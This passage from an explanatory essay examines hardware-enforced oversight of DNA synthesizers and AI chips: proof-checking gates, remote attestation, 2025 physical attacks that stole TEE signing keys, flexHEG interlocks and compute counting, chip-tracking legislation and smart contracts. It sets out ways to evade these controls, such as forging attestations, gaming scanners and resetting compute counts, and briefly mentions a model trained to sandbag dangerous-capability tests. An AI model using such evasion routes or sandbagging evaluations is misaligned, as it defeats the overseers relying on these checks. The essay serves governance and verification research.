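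Sampling works much better against a factory that alters its masks, because every chip made from those masks has the trojan. *p* is then 100%, and one good inspection is enough. To alter only a few chips, the factory would need a second set of masks, which can cost millions of dollars for an advanced process. Large samples are therefore needed mainly to catch chips swapped after manufacture, and an infrared camera can check every chip for cruder swaps.

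### Spreading the trust

In split manufacturing, an advanced factory makes the transistors and a second, trusted factory adds the upper layers of wiring. Staff at the first factory don't know how the transistors will connect, so they can't easily tell where a trojan would be useful. The two factories have to align their layers precisely, which adds cost and spoils some chips. Design software also places connected cells close together, so an attacker can guess many of the missing wires.

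Split manufacturing depends on keeping the design secret, but inspection works best with an open design because, as Huang points out, inspectors of a closed one don't know what they are looking for. An agreement between rivals would almost certainly need an open design, and publishing it would reveal to the first factory what split manufacturing is meant to hide.

Buying checkers from several factories avoids this conflict. Suppose a synthesizer has three checkers, each from a different factory, and its pumps run only if all three accept the proof. One sound checker is then enough to block a bad command. This requires two extra chips and causes more mistaken refusals. A trojan in one checker could still leak a key, so each checker should have its own key, and anyone relying on their signatures should require all three.

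The same approach is much harder for AI accelerators. Running every calculation on three makes of chip would roughly triple the cost, and different designs round numbers differently, so even chips that nobody had tampered with would sometimes give different results. There are also very few suppliers, as only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make logic chips with the most advanced processes, and TSMC makes most of them. All three buy their most advanced printing machines from one Dutch company, ASML. If the United States and China agreed to restrict AI chips, China would have to trust accelerators made in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, and the United States would have to trust those that China made for its own use.

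A checker doesn't need to be made in an advanced factory, because even a slow processor like Silver could probably check most proofs in time. Factories in China, the United States, Taiwan and Europe can make chips at 90 nm. Each party to an agreement could make its own checker from a shared open design, and the gate would require both checkers to accept. Neither party would have to rely on the other's checker to block a bad command, although either could build a checker that refuses everything. Chips made at 90 nm are also easier to inspect because their features are larger than those of newer chips.

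This works well for a synthesizer because the checkers can cut power to its pumps. But an AI accelerator is itself an advanced chip, and a trojan inside it could make it ignore the checkers' refusal. The checkers would therefore need to control something the accelerator can't work without, such as its electricity or the key that decrypts its programs.

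## How a device shows others what it is running

Remote attestation lets an inspector check from a distance which program a proof checker is running, even months after delivery. The inspector queries the device and compares its signed answer with the program the device is supposed to be running.

### A challenge and its answer

In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues name the roles in this exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334 in 2023.

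| Role | Task | Who might do it for a DNA synthesizer |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The proof checker |
| Endorser | Vouches for the Attester's key and hardware | The chip's maker |
| Reference Value Provider | Publishes the measurements to expect | The team that verified the checker |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those values | An inspectorate's server |
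| Relying Party | Acts on the result | A regulator or treaty partner |

A typical exchange has five steps:

1. The Verifier sends the device a new random number.
2. The device measures its software by computing a hash, a number of typically 256 bits that depends on every byte of the program.
3. The chip signs the random number and the hash with its secret key.
4. The Verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key to the maker's.
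5. The Verifier compares the hash with the expected value and sends the result to the Relying Party.

The random number prevents the owner from replaying an earlier answer. The hash makes it impractical to substitute another program, because finding one with the same 256-bit hash would take around 2^256 attempts. Intel also suggests checking that the machine has the right security updates.

Software usually loads in stages. Permanent code in the chip measures the next program by recording a hash of it, and that program then measures the operating system before starting it. An altered program could record false hashes for later stages, but the stage before it has already recorded the altered program's own hash. Nothing measures the permanent code, which is called the root of trust because everyone has to assume it behaves correctly.

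A valid answer shows only that someone with the chip's key signed that hash after the challenge was sent. If the key has never left the chip, the chip must have loaded that software. The hash identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. For a proof checker, a theorem about the program's exact bytes can supply that argument, and Metamath Zero is designed to have such a theorem. The chip may also have measured the program long before signing, so an attacker who takes control of the program after it has loaded may leave the hash unchanged. The answer also doesn't show where the chip is or whether anyone has opened the machine around it.

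### Trusted execution environments

Cloud companies already offer remote attestation with trusted execution environments, parts of a processor meant to run code privately and unaltered even if the rest of the machine is compromised. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent. Nvidia's AI accelerators have a similar feature, but it needs one of these protected virtual machines on the main processor, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

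The processor encrypts whatever it sends to the separate memory modules. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, traces a weakness in this encryption to SGX's move from PCs to servers. To protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, Intel switched to a method that always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. Someone watching the traffic can therefore tell when a value recurs at an address, and sometimes work out what it is. The server version also dropped protections against altering memory and replaying old contents.

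### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on these systems, all of which need physical access to the server.

| Attack | Researchers | Memory type | Equipment | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | Stole an SGX signing key |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven | DDR4 | Under €50 | Unknown | Broke the integrity of protected memory and extracted data |
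| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech and Purdue | DDR5, used in newer servers | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | Stole signing keys from fully updated Intel machines; also broke AMD's protection |

The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that says TEE.fail takes three minutes. Either would fit into a maintenance visit. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, which made the threat seem much less likely. KU Leuven adds that Battering RAM works despite the software fixes Intel and AMD introduced after an earlier attack by the same team.

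The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a stolen key lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without SGX's protection. With TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues took keys from machines that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", its highest status. This let them sign any statement, and Intel's standard check accepted one with nonsensical measurements. The signatures were mathematically valid, but a valid signature proves that a statement came from the chip only if nobody else has the key.

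The researchers also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. A customer who checked it would have believed that an unprotected AI program was running under protection. They extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

They also targeted Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all hold the same master key. By attacking one machine, they could obtain the key and read the whole network's confidential data without forging an attestation. Satellite television cards that shared a key had the same weakness.

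### The makers' replies

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain out of scope, meaning the product was never supposed to stop them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix for the same reason. Intel also told the researchers that updating the processor's internal code can't change how the processor encrypts memory, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable.

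Schneier objects that physical access is the threat these systems are supposed to address. The makers' position works for a customer who trusts the cloud provider, but not for an agreement to restrict AI, because the party being checked owns the server.

Intel's 2026 guide to its memory protection describes a TDX mode with a cryptographic integrity check. Such a check can detect altered data but not an attacker who only watches memory traffic, as in WireTap and TEE.fail. The main addition in 2026 is a way to show who owns a machine.

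### Who guards the building

A TDX attestation from a server at an ordinary hosting company looks the same as one from a server in an attacker's garage, so its value depends on who guards the machine. Birkholz and colleagues anticipated this in 2023 and suggested that owners could run their own Endorser, which would vouch only for their devices.

Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a machine with a particular identity number belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from July, describes it. The owner or a company acting for the owner signs the endorsement, not Intel. A Verifier that requires an endorsement from a trusted cloud company would reject the garage server, even if its Intel signature was genuine. The endorsement does not show how well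 the owner guards the machine. Intel has released open-source tools for making and checking endorsements.

The large cloud providers differ in what they vouch for, according to the Ritual employee's post.

| Provider | Does it sign for the machine? | What outsiders can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nitro system) | Yes, in the same document as the measurements | That the program is safe from Amazon itself |
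| Microsoft Azure | Yes, through its own certificates | That Microsoft's software layer matches the source code it published |
| Google Cloud | Not for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines in early 2026 | What the startup software does, since Google publishes the program but not its source code |
| OVH and similar hosts | No | That the server is in the host's building |

Google was reportedly working on a way to link its attestations to its own machines. Amazon's single signature is the easiest to check, but Nitro doesn't protect a program from an Amazon insider with physical access. Customers of all three large providers end up trusting the operator.

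*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes combining the chip maker's signature with one from a security chip that the data centre controls. It assumes that a provider won't tamper with its own servers because discovery would ruin its reputation. That is plausible for a company with thousands of customers, but much less so if a government orders the company to hide something and protects it from the consequences.

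Blockchain networks had relied on attestation to let anyone contribute a machine without having to be trusted. After the attacks, every network that published a response either added further controls on who could join or already had them. Chuang and colleagues report that several are adopting location checks or lists of individual processors known to be in secure places.

### Several operators

Running the same job at several companies makes a false result easier to catch, because one honest operator is enough to expose a disagreement. But if the job uses a secret, each additional operator is another place from which it can leak. Suppose each of five operators has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest. All five are dishonest with probability

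0.05^5 ≈ 1 in 3 million,

but at least one of them is dishonest with probability

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%.

The operators may not be independent. One government could secretly compel all the companies in its territory, and one flaw could affect every processor of the same model. Spreading the job across countries and chip makers makes a false result less likely to pass, but doesn't remove the risk to the secret. Splitting the secret so that no operator holds all of it would help, but would slow computation and increase network traffic.

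Proof checking works well when there are several operators because the check needs no secret. Anybody with the specification, the command and the proof can repeat it and should get the same answer. A drug company that wants to keep its DNA sequence confidential could supply a zero-knowledge proof. Attestation is then needed only to show which commands the synthesizer actually carried out, because an outsider can't recompute that.

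### What a treaty partner would have to see

Suppose two countries agree to put proof gates on their DNA synthesizers, and each wants to monitor the other's. A fresh attestation should include hashes of both the checker and the specification, because a sound checker can still enforce a weakened specification. The checker should also number and sign every command it passes. If the partner receives numbers 1 to 40 and then 42, it knows that command 41 is missing.

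The Verifier should accept only keys on a list drawn up by joint inspectors, not every key the chip's maker has certified. The inspectors would also have to confirm that the checker controls the synthesizer's pumps, and then seal the connection. Otherwise, a disconnected checker could send correct answers while the synthesizer ran without it. The inspectorate should be the Endorser, because an ownership endorsement signed by the synthesizer's owner, the party under suspicion, would add little.

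With a stolen key, the owner can defeat the remote part of this arrangement by disconnecting the real checker, answering each challenge from an ordinary computer and inventing a log with no missing numbers. The forged answers look exactly like real ones. Elod points out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's forum, that somebody could steal a second-hand processor's key months or years before anyone installs the processor. The inspectors should therefore examine the checker and then have it generate its key in their presence.

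### Revoking a stolen key

Once somebody discovers the theft, the Endorser has to revoke the key's certificate, and every Verifier has to learn of the revocation. The draft for Intel's ownership endorsements has no way to revoke a single endorsement directly, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years unless the issuer chooses a shorter period. Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset when a machine changes owner, which gives the machine a new identity that the old endorsement doesn't match.

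A reset protects less well against a thief, who could keep presenting the old key with the old endorsement until one of them expires or somebody revokes a certificate behind the endorsement. An inspectorate could limit the problem by signing each small batch of endorsements under a separate certificate, so that revoking one certificate wouldn't disable every synthesizer in the country. It could also issue endorsements that expire after a week.

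Whether a Verifier detects missing security fixes depends partly on its settings. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the company published new reference data for a set of TDX security fixes on 10 February 2026, but Verifiers on the default setting will not receive it until 10 February 2027. Until then, those Verifiers can accept a server without the fixes as up to date. The delay gives cloud companies time to install updates, but a treaty partner should choose the early setting.

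These measures don't help until the theft is discovered, because the inspectorate will keep renewing the endorsement. Inspectors could instead replace the key at every visit, even if they suspect nothing. If they visited every 90 days, a stolen key would work for at most 90 days. To steal the next key, the owner would have to break in again without disturbing the new seals.

### How much harm one stolen key can do

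A synthesizer that makes one sequence a day could make 90 unchecked sequences in 90 days, and even one dangerous sequence may be too many. For synthesizers, attestation is at best a backup to a gate that the owner can't disconnect.

One stolen key matters less for training large AI models, provided the Verifier accepts each key for only one machine. If a training run needs 10,000 accelerators in servers of eight, one forged server would hide 0.08% of them. If the Verifier didn't check for duplicates, an owner could use the same key for all 1,250 servers. But requiring unique keys is a much weaker barrier when the attack is quick to repeat. An owner who spent 15 minutes on each server could steal all 1,250 keys in about 310 hours of work, or two working weeks for four technicians.

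A proof checker can avoid this weakness by keeping everything in on-chip memory, which also protects against Rowhammer. The program and the key would then not have to cross the wires that WireTap and TEE.fail read. The owner would have to attack the chip itself, which usually takes more skill and better equipment. The servers that run AI accelerators can't do this, because they need far more memory than fits on a processor.

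## AI chips that run only approved workloads

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI chips to run only programs that come with a proof of compliance with the chip's specification. They compare this to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy government experts before it sells a medicine, except that the chips would do the enforcing. Drug regulators can weigh trial results and ask questions, but a chip can only check a proof of a precise theorem, and nobody can yet express the safety of a large neural network as such a theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro also list simpler limits on AI hardware that don't require a theorem about the AI.

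### Expiry dates, locations and tokens

The simplest limit is an expiry date, after which a program no longer runs. To enforce it, the chip needs its own clock that the owner cannot turn back.

To enforce a location limit, a chip needs a reliable way to establish where it is. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a satellite positioning module, but an owner can feed the receiver false signals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a trusted server instead measure how long the chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a signed answer within 5 milliseconds, the signals have travelled at most 1,500 km there and back, so the chip is within 750 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away. An owner can delay an answer but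 not speed it up, so interference only makes the chip seem farther away. Ordinary network delays have the same effect, so the check usually establishes only the country. The check also requires the chip's key to stay secret, since a thief who extracted it could answer from any computer in Singapore.

Tegmark and Omohundro credit the physicist Anthony Aguirre with the idea of a "crypto drip", a steady supply of digital tokens that a chip needs to keep running. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its chips. If the tokens expire quickly, the regulator can shut the whole project down by withholding new ones.

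A token can be a signed message that names one chip, carries a serial number and permits a fixed amount of computing. The chip rejects any serial number it has already used, so copying tokens is pointless. If each token lasts an hour, 10,000 chips need 240,000 tokens a day, which a server can easily sign. If unused tokens stay valid for a month, an owner could stockpile them and keep running chips for a month after the regulator cuts off the supply. Tokens that expire after a day prevent this, but a day-long outage at the regulator would then stop every chip.

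None of these limits depends on what the program does. A chip with a valid token, in the right country and before the expiry date, will run a program whether it is designing a virus or a vaccine.

### A second chip in a sealed box

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a plan for monitoring computation on AI chips. David Dalrymple devised it, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple to develop it. In their version, each accelerator shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which has a published design and can read the data and instructions going in and out of the accelerator. The guarantee processor can sign a claim about a model, such as that its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, without revealing anything else about the model. It can also block work that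 breaks a rule.

Such an enclosure is difficult to use in a data centre because the chips' heat has to leave through a wall that no probe can penetrate. An Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal foam with no straight path through it, and radio sensors would monitor the foam's exact shape. With liquid cooling, the coolant inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

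Accelerators also break down. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 of them, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. If about 300 were hardware faults, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would have about nine faults a year at the same rate. Restarting clears some faults. For the rest, the designers would have to include spare accelerators or let technicians open the rack, which would give them a chance to tamper with it on every visit.

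### The interlock

An attacker may be able to feed false readings to a guarantee processor that only monitors the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour an "interlock", which sits on the only path into and out of the accelerator. It can block a command by not passing it on, so a proof gate needs to be there. The interlock's designers also don't have to trust the accelerator's internal workings or know much about them.

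The interlock encrypts all data that leaves the enclosure. Before a job starts, the operator declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then makes a random key for its accelerator's output and sends the key only to the approved recipients. No other accelerator can read the data, so the owner can't secretly enlarge the cluster. To save time, all recipients of one accelerator's output share a key. An attacker who breaks into one enclosure could therefore read, and perhaps forge, messages from every accelerator that sends data to it.

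For Nvidia's H100, an older accelerator, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, so the total computation it needs depends on where the interlock is placed.

| Data that the interlock encrypts | Data rate | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the accelerator and its memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| Between neighbouring accelerators | 900 GB/s | 3% |
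| Towards the wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

The cheapest place for the interlock is the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already fits its own controllers to Nvidia racks, so another company could plausibly supply one that contains a guarantee processor. However, data moving between accelerators in the same rack would not pass through the interlock. This matters little for large training runs, because a rack of 72 accelerators, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, does about 7.5 × 10²² operations in 30 days, less than 1% of 10²⁵. It matters more for running a dangerous model that is already trained, because one rack may be enough.

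### Checking what the accelerator does

Training a model and using one both consist mostly of multiplying matrices, so reading the data isn't enough to tell them apart. Automated scanning looks for outward signs, such as power use, memory use and the pattern of traffic between accelerators, and doesn't require developers to change their software. But a developer with a copy of the scanner can adjust forbidden work until it passes, much as Volkswagen adjusted its cars to pass emissions tests. Keeping the scanner secret would make evasion riskier, as would rescanning old records with later versions. However, rival countries are unlikely to accept a secret scanner in their own data centres.

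A check against a declared compute graph is harder to fool. The developer lists each step of the computation, the data it uses and where the result goes, and the guarantee processor checks that the accelerator follows the list. If the developer submits the whole list in advance, the guarantee processor can check it against the rules before anything runs. This advance check is the closest that flexHEG comes to proof-carrying code. It doesn't suit the many current models that use different parts of their network for different words, because developers can't list the exact steps beforehand. They would instead declare each step as it happens, so the guarantee processor could halt a job after finding a violation but might not prevent it.

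To catch false declarations, the guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the work. Petrie and Aarne want it to match the speed of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Suppose it rechecks one step in 192. A developer who falsifies *m* steps then escapes detection with probability

(191/192)^*m*,

which falls to 5% at *m* = 574. A long training run has many millions of steps, so cheating on a large scale would soon come to light. The comparison has to allow for differences in rounding, though, and a careful cheat might exploit that allowance.

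The declarations also add up to a lot of data. Petrie and Aarne assume ten steps a second per accelerator and a kilobyte per step, which comes to a gigabyte a second for 100,000 accelerators. Ten is probably too low, since training software often issues thousands of steps a second. The guarantee processors would have to summarise the record as they went along.

### Counting operations across many chips

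The number of arithmetic operations that went into a model is easy to summarise, and regulators use it as a rough guide to what the model can do. Suppose 10,000 accelerators each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 30 days. Together they do

10⁴ × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (30 × 86,400) ≈ 10²⁵

operations, the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. A developer could try to hide this run by claiming that 80% of the accelerators were answering customers' questions, which would leave only 2 × 10²⁴ operations for training.

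Passing a single running total from chip to chip would count some work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends the new result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each interlock therefore keeps a separate count for every chip:

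1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory. Its interlock then starts counting from zero under a new identity number.
2. The interlock attaches its full list of counts to everything its accelerator sends.
3. The receiving interlock compares that list with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip.

If *L*ᵢ(*s*) is the count that interlock *i* holds for chip *s*, then a message from interlock *j* changes it to

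max(*L*ᵢ(*s*), *L*ⱼ(*s*)),

and the sum of *L*ᵢ(*s*) over all chips *s* is the total that could have influenced *i*'s data. In the example, A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. Receiving the same list twice changes nothing. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so the list for 10,000 chips fills 0.28 megabytes. The developer who claimed that 80% of the accelerators were serving customers would be caught, because the finished model would carry counts from all 10,000.

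The interlock still has to determine how many operations its own accelerator has done. It could use the accelerator's built-in counters, the code the accelerator runs or its power use, and an error in any of these would carry over into the total.

A developer could also disguise the results of an earlier run as fresh training data, which would reset the count to zero. One defence is for an auditor to inspect incoming data and sign a hash of it. Another is to delay unexplained data before a run can use it. If each run is limited to 10²⁶ operations and the delay is three months, reaching 10²⁷ operations takes ten runs and nine delays, or more than two years. Small amounts of data could enter freely as long as the interlock logged them.

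Even a perfect count becomes less informative over time. Training methods keep improving, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year.

### From counting to safety

Other claims about a workload range from easy to impossible to check.

| Claim | How a device could check it | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing a model took | Counts from every interlock | Detailed design |
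| Which code and weights are running | Compare their hashes with approved ones | Available now, but only as secure as the chip's key |
| That a particular test was run on a model | Run the test inside protected hardware and sign the score | Prototype |
| That training avoided a certain method | Analyse the compute graph | Research problem |
| That a model is safe | Unknown | No usable specification |

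Hashes settle identity, provided that someone has approved the exact code and weights beforehand and does so again after every update.

A signed test score is useful because the developer can keep the weights private and the evaluator can keep the questions private. But the signature covers only the score, and a developer could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills. Petrie and colleagues call defending against this a very difficult open problem.

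To support a claim that some work did not happen, such as secret training, a company has to show what all its chips were doing the whole time. If its chips could have done 10²⁵ operations in a month and signed records account for 9.5 × 10²⁴, any hidden run used at most 5 × 10²³. This works only if inspectors know about every chip the company owns.

Safety is harder for a chip to check. A program that searches software for security holes does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the holes or exploit them, so no chip can tell the difference. In Dalrymple's original version of flexHEG, bug-free chips would have enforced internationally agreed rules by themselves, without reporting to anyone or requiring the authorities to know where they were. That comes close to what Tegmark and Omohundro want. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that key parts of that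 design are probably infeasible, at least at first, partly because nobody can define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check them. They also doubted that anyone could justify so much trust in untried hardware. Early versions would need inspections, and inspectors need a register of who owns each chip. Their conclusion is strong evidence against expecting a complete proof gate for AI soon, since it comes from people who wanted to build one.

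### Zero-knowledge proofs of AI workloads

A zero-knowledge proof could support some of these claims without a trusted chip. A company would publish a fingerprint of its model's weights and prove that a given answer came from those weights. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The run itself takes about a second or less, so proving it took very roughly a thousand times as long.

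Training takes far longer to prove. In the same year, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues took 15 minutes to prove a single training step, on 16 pictures, for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Researchers have since made such proofs faster, but even if proving took only a hundred times as long as training, proving a 30-day run would take more than eight years on the same chips.

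Petrie and Aarne describe flexHEG's automatic check as a "hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof". It would take far less computation than a mathematical zero-knowledge proof and be nearly as private. But it produces a signature, so a stolen signing key would defeat it too.

### Changing the rules

A guarantee processor would accept a new rule only if at least *k* of *n* named parties had signed it. With *n* = 5 and *k* = 3, for example, no two parties could impose or block a rule. Adjusting a limit within an agreed range might need fewer signatures than replacing all the software.

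An owner who disliked a new rule could choose not to install it. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose making the accelerator stop unless it regularly receives a licence, which states the oldest version of the rules that it may run. This is a slower form of Aguirre's token supply. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. A one-way data link could deliver licences to a secure site more often without letting secrets out.

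Dalrymple's original plan also included permanent limits on future rules, such as a ban on making chips report to the authorities. In Tegmark and Omohundro's terms, these limits are a provable meta-contract. Somebody would have to define "backdoor" and "reporting" in a formal language and enforce the limits with software that nobody could ever change, even to fix a mistake. Petrie and colleagues think early versions most likely can't include such limits.

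### Time, cost and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne outline a development project that would cost between $10 million and $100 million.

| Part | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12 to 44 |
| Compute graphs and tools to check them | About 24 |
| Automatic rule checks | 4 for basic rules, at least 10 more for advanced ones |

The work would take roughly 40 to 90 person-years in total, which is small for the AI industry. AI agents could probably reduce the software work, as they did for the xv6 operating system, but they can do less to speed up manufacturing and replacing hardware. Petrie and Aarne think that if the equipment can easily be fitted to existing accelerators, it could be in use within two to four years. Otherwise, manufacturers would have to build it into new accelerators, which would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace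 the old ones from leading AI development. Counting from April 2025, that would be between late 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for this decade.

One prototype measures an accelerator's power use. Power readings are hard to falsify without altering the hardware, but they give only a rough idea of what the accelerator is computing. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on signed records of how a model was trained, using the secure features of existing processors. Such records could be ready much sooner, but they rely on the kind of hardware that researchers broke with cheap equipment in 2025.

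A manufacturer could also act through a software update. Nvidia's accelerators reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, some of which can access the whole chip. With Nvidia's help, one of these could serve as a crude guarantee processor. Outsiders would find it hard to audit because the design is proprietary.

### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers in the United States have concentrated on where AI chips are. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters about plans for a law that would track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. Later that month, eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which took up the tracking. It would require manufacturers to include technology that verifies a chip's location before they export it, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce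 bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

A House committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. A "chip security mechanism" can be software, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic inspections. The Commerce Department chooses which mechanism to require and has a year to do so, instead of the 180 days in the original bill. Within the same year, it must also require reports whenever somebody tampers with a mechanism or a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. This criticism is sound, but unannounced inspections would largely address it.

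The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not comment, and Foster is a cosponsor of the bill. His account is still plausible, because in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. But a tool for willing customers doesn't have to withstand smugglers, so even if Nvidia can track its chips, the association could be right that nobody has tested such tracking against determined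 opponents.

*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assesses what location checks can and can't do for export controls. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published it in 2026. An introduction to it, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Timing a chip's responses could show that it has moved to another country, or at least that it has stopped responding. If a customer in China rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet, however, the check won't detect it, because the chip is where it should be.

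The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Newsroom America described it as one of three chip-security bills that Congress might add to the defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to add three export-control bills. The best known of these would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congressional leaders had not yet released the defence bill's text, so neither the Act's inclusion nor its final wording was confirmed.

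Even if the Act passes unchanged, an exported chip will not have to check a proof, or even a licence, before it runs a program. A failed location check will trigger a report to the Commerce Department, but the Act doesn't require the chip to stop working. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before connecting to other chips, but it would not check what its operator was computing.

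## Agreements enforced by code, and the record of smart contracts

Smart contracts, the blockchain programs that provable contracts generalise, already enforce agreements on a large scale, though nearly all of those agreements are about money. Their code is usually public, some hold hundreds of millions of dollars, and thieves attack them constantly. Their record is therefore good evidence of how well rules written in code withstand deliberate attack.

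Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who also studied law, set out the idea of smart contracts in 1997, by which, as Omohundro points out, he meant contracts enforced by hardware or software instead of the law. His simplest example was a vending machine, which gives a drink to anybody with the right coins and is secure enough as long as the cash inside is worth less than the cost of breaking in. Another was a car bought on credit. If the buyer stopped paying, the lock would give the bank control of the keys, and the final payment would permanently end the bank's access. Szabo saw that such rules need exceptions, for example to keep a car from shutting down on a motorway.

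Ethereum, a ledger that thousands of computers keep synchronized, launched in 2015 and made the idea practical for money. Anyone can publish a program on it and send money to that program. The computers all run the program and compare results, so no single operator can change the outcome.

### A constraint instead of a script

A smart contract is a function *f*. When a request *r* arrives and the accounts are in state *s*, the contract carries out the action *f*(*s*, *r*), which its programmer fixed in advance. A provable contract is a condition *C*(*s*, *r*, *a*). The parties choose the action *a*, and the contract carries it out only if somebody proves that the condition holds. A programmer can turn any smart contract into a provable one by choosing the condition

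*a* = *f*(*s*, *r*),

which permits exactly one action for each request. Other conditions permit many actions, and that is the generalisation.

The programmer of a provable contract no longer has to foresee every useful action, but still has to foresee every harmful one. If the contract's condition fails to rule out a harmful action, the contract will carry out that action when given a valid proof. Provable contracts can run on the same machines as smart contracts, since an Ethereum program can check a proof.

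### Two laboratories and a limit

Suppose laboratories A and B each agree to use at most 100 units of computing a month. A sealed gate controls each laboratory's chips and records *u*, the amount used so far. A program that needs at most *c* units may run only if

*u* + *c* ≤ 100.

The laboratory submits the program, the number *c* and a proof that the program never uses more than *c* units.

| Laboratory | Used so far | What it submits | What the gate does |
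|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | Valid proof for *c* = 25 | Runs the program; A's total can't pass 95 |
| B | 90 | Valid proof for *c* = 15 | Refuses, because the total could reach 105 |
| B | 90 | Faulty proof for *c* = 5 | Refuses; B's total stays at 90 |
| B | 90 | No proof | Refuses; B's total stays at 90 |

Neither laboratory has to trust the other's programs, but A still needs to know that B's gate is in place. The contract could require a signed report from each gate at the end of the month, and release the next 100 units only when both reports arrive.

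If B's report never comes, the contract can't tell whether B has removed its gate or a cable has broken. If the contract stops both laboratories, B can shut A down by staying silent. If it frees A from the limit, A has a reason to cut B's cable. If it waits, B can cheat for as long as it likes. The laboratories have to choose a response in advance. A few days' grace followed by an inspection is probably best, but then people make the decision instead of the contract.

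### The DAO

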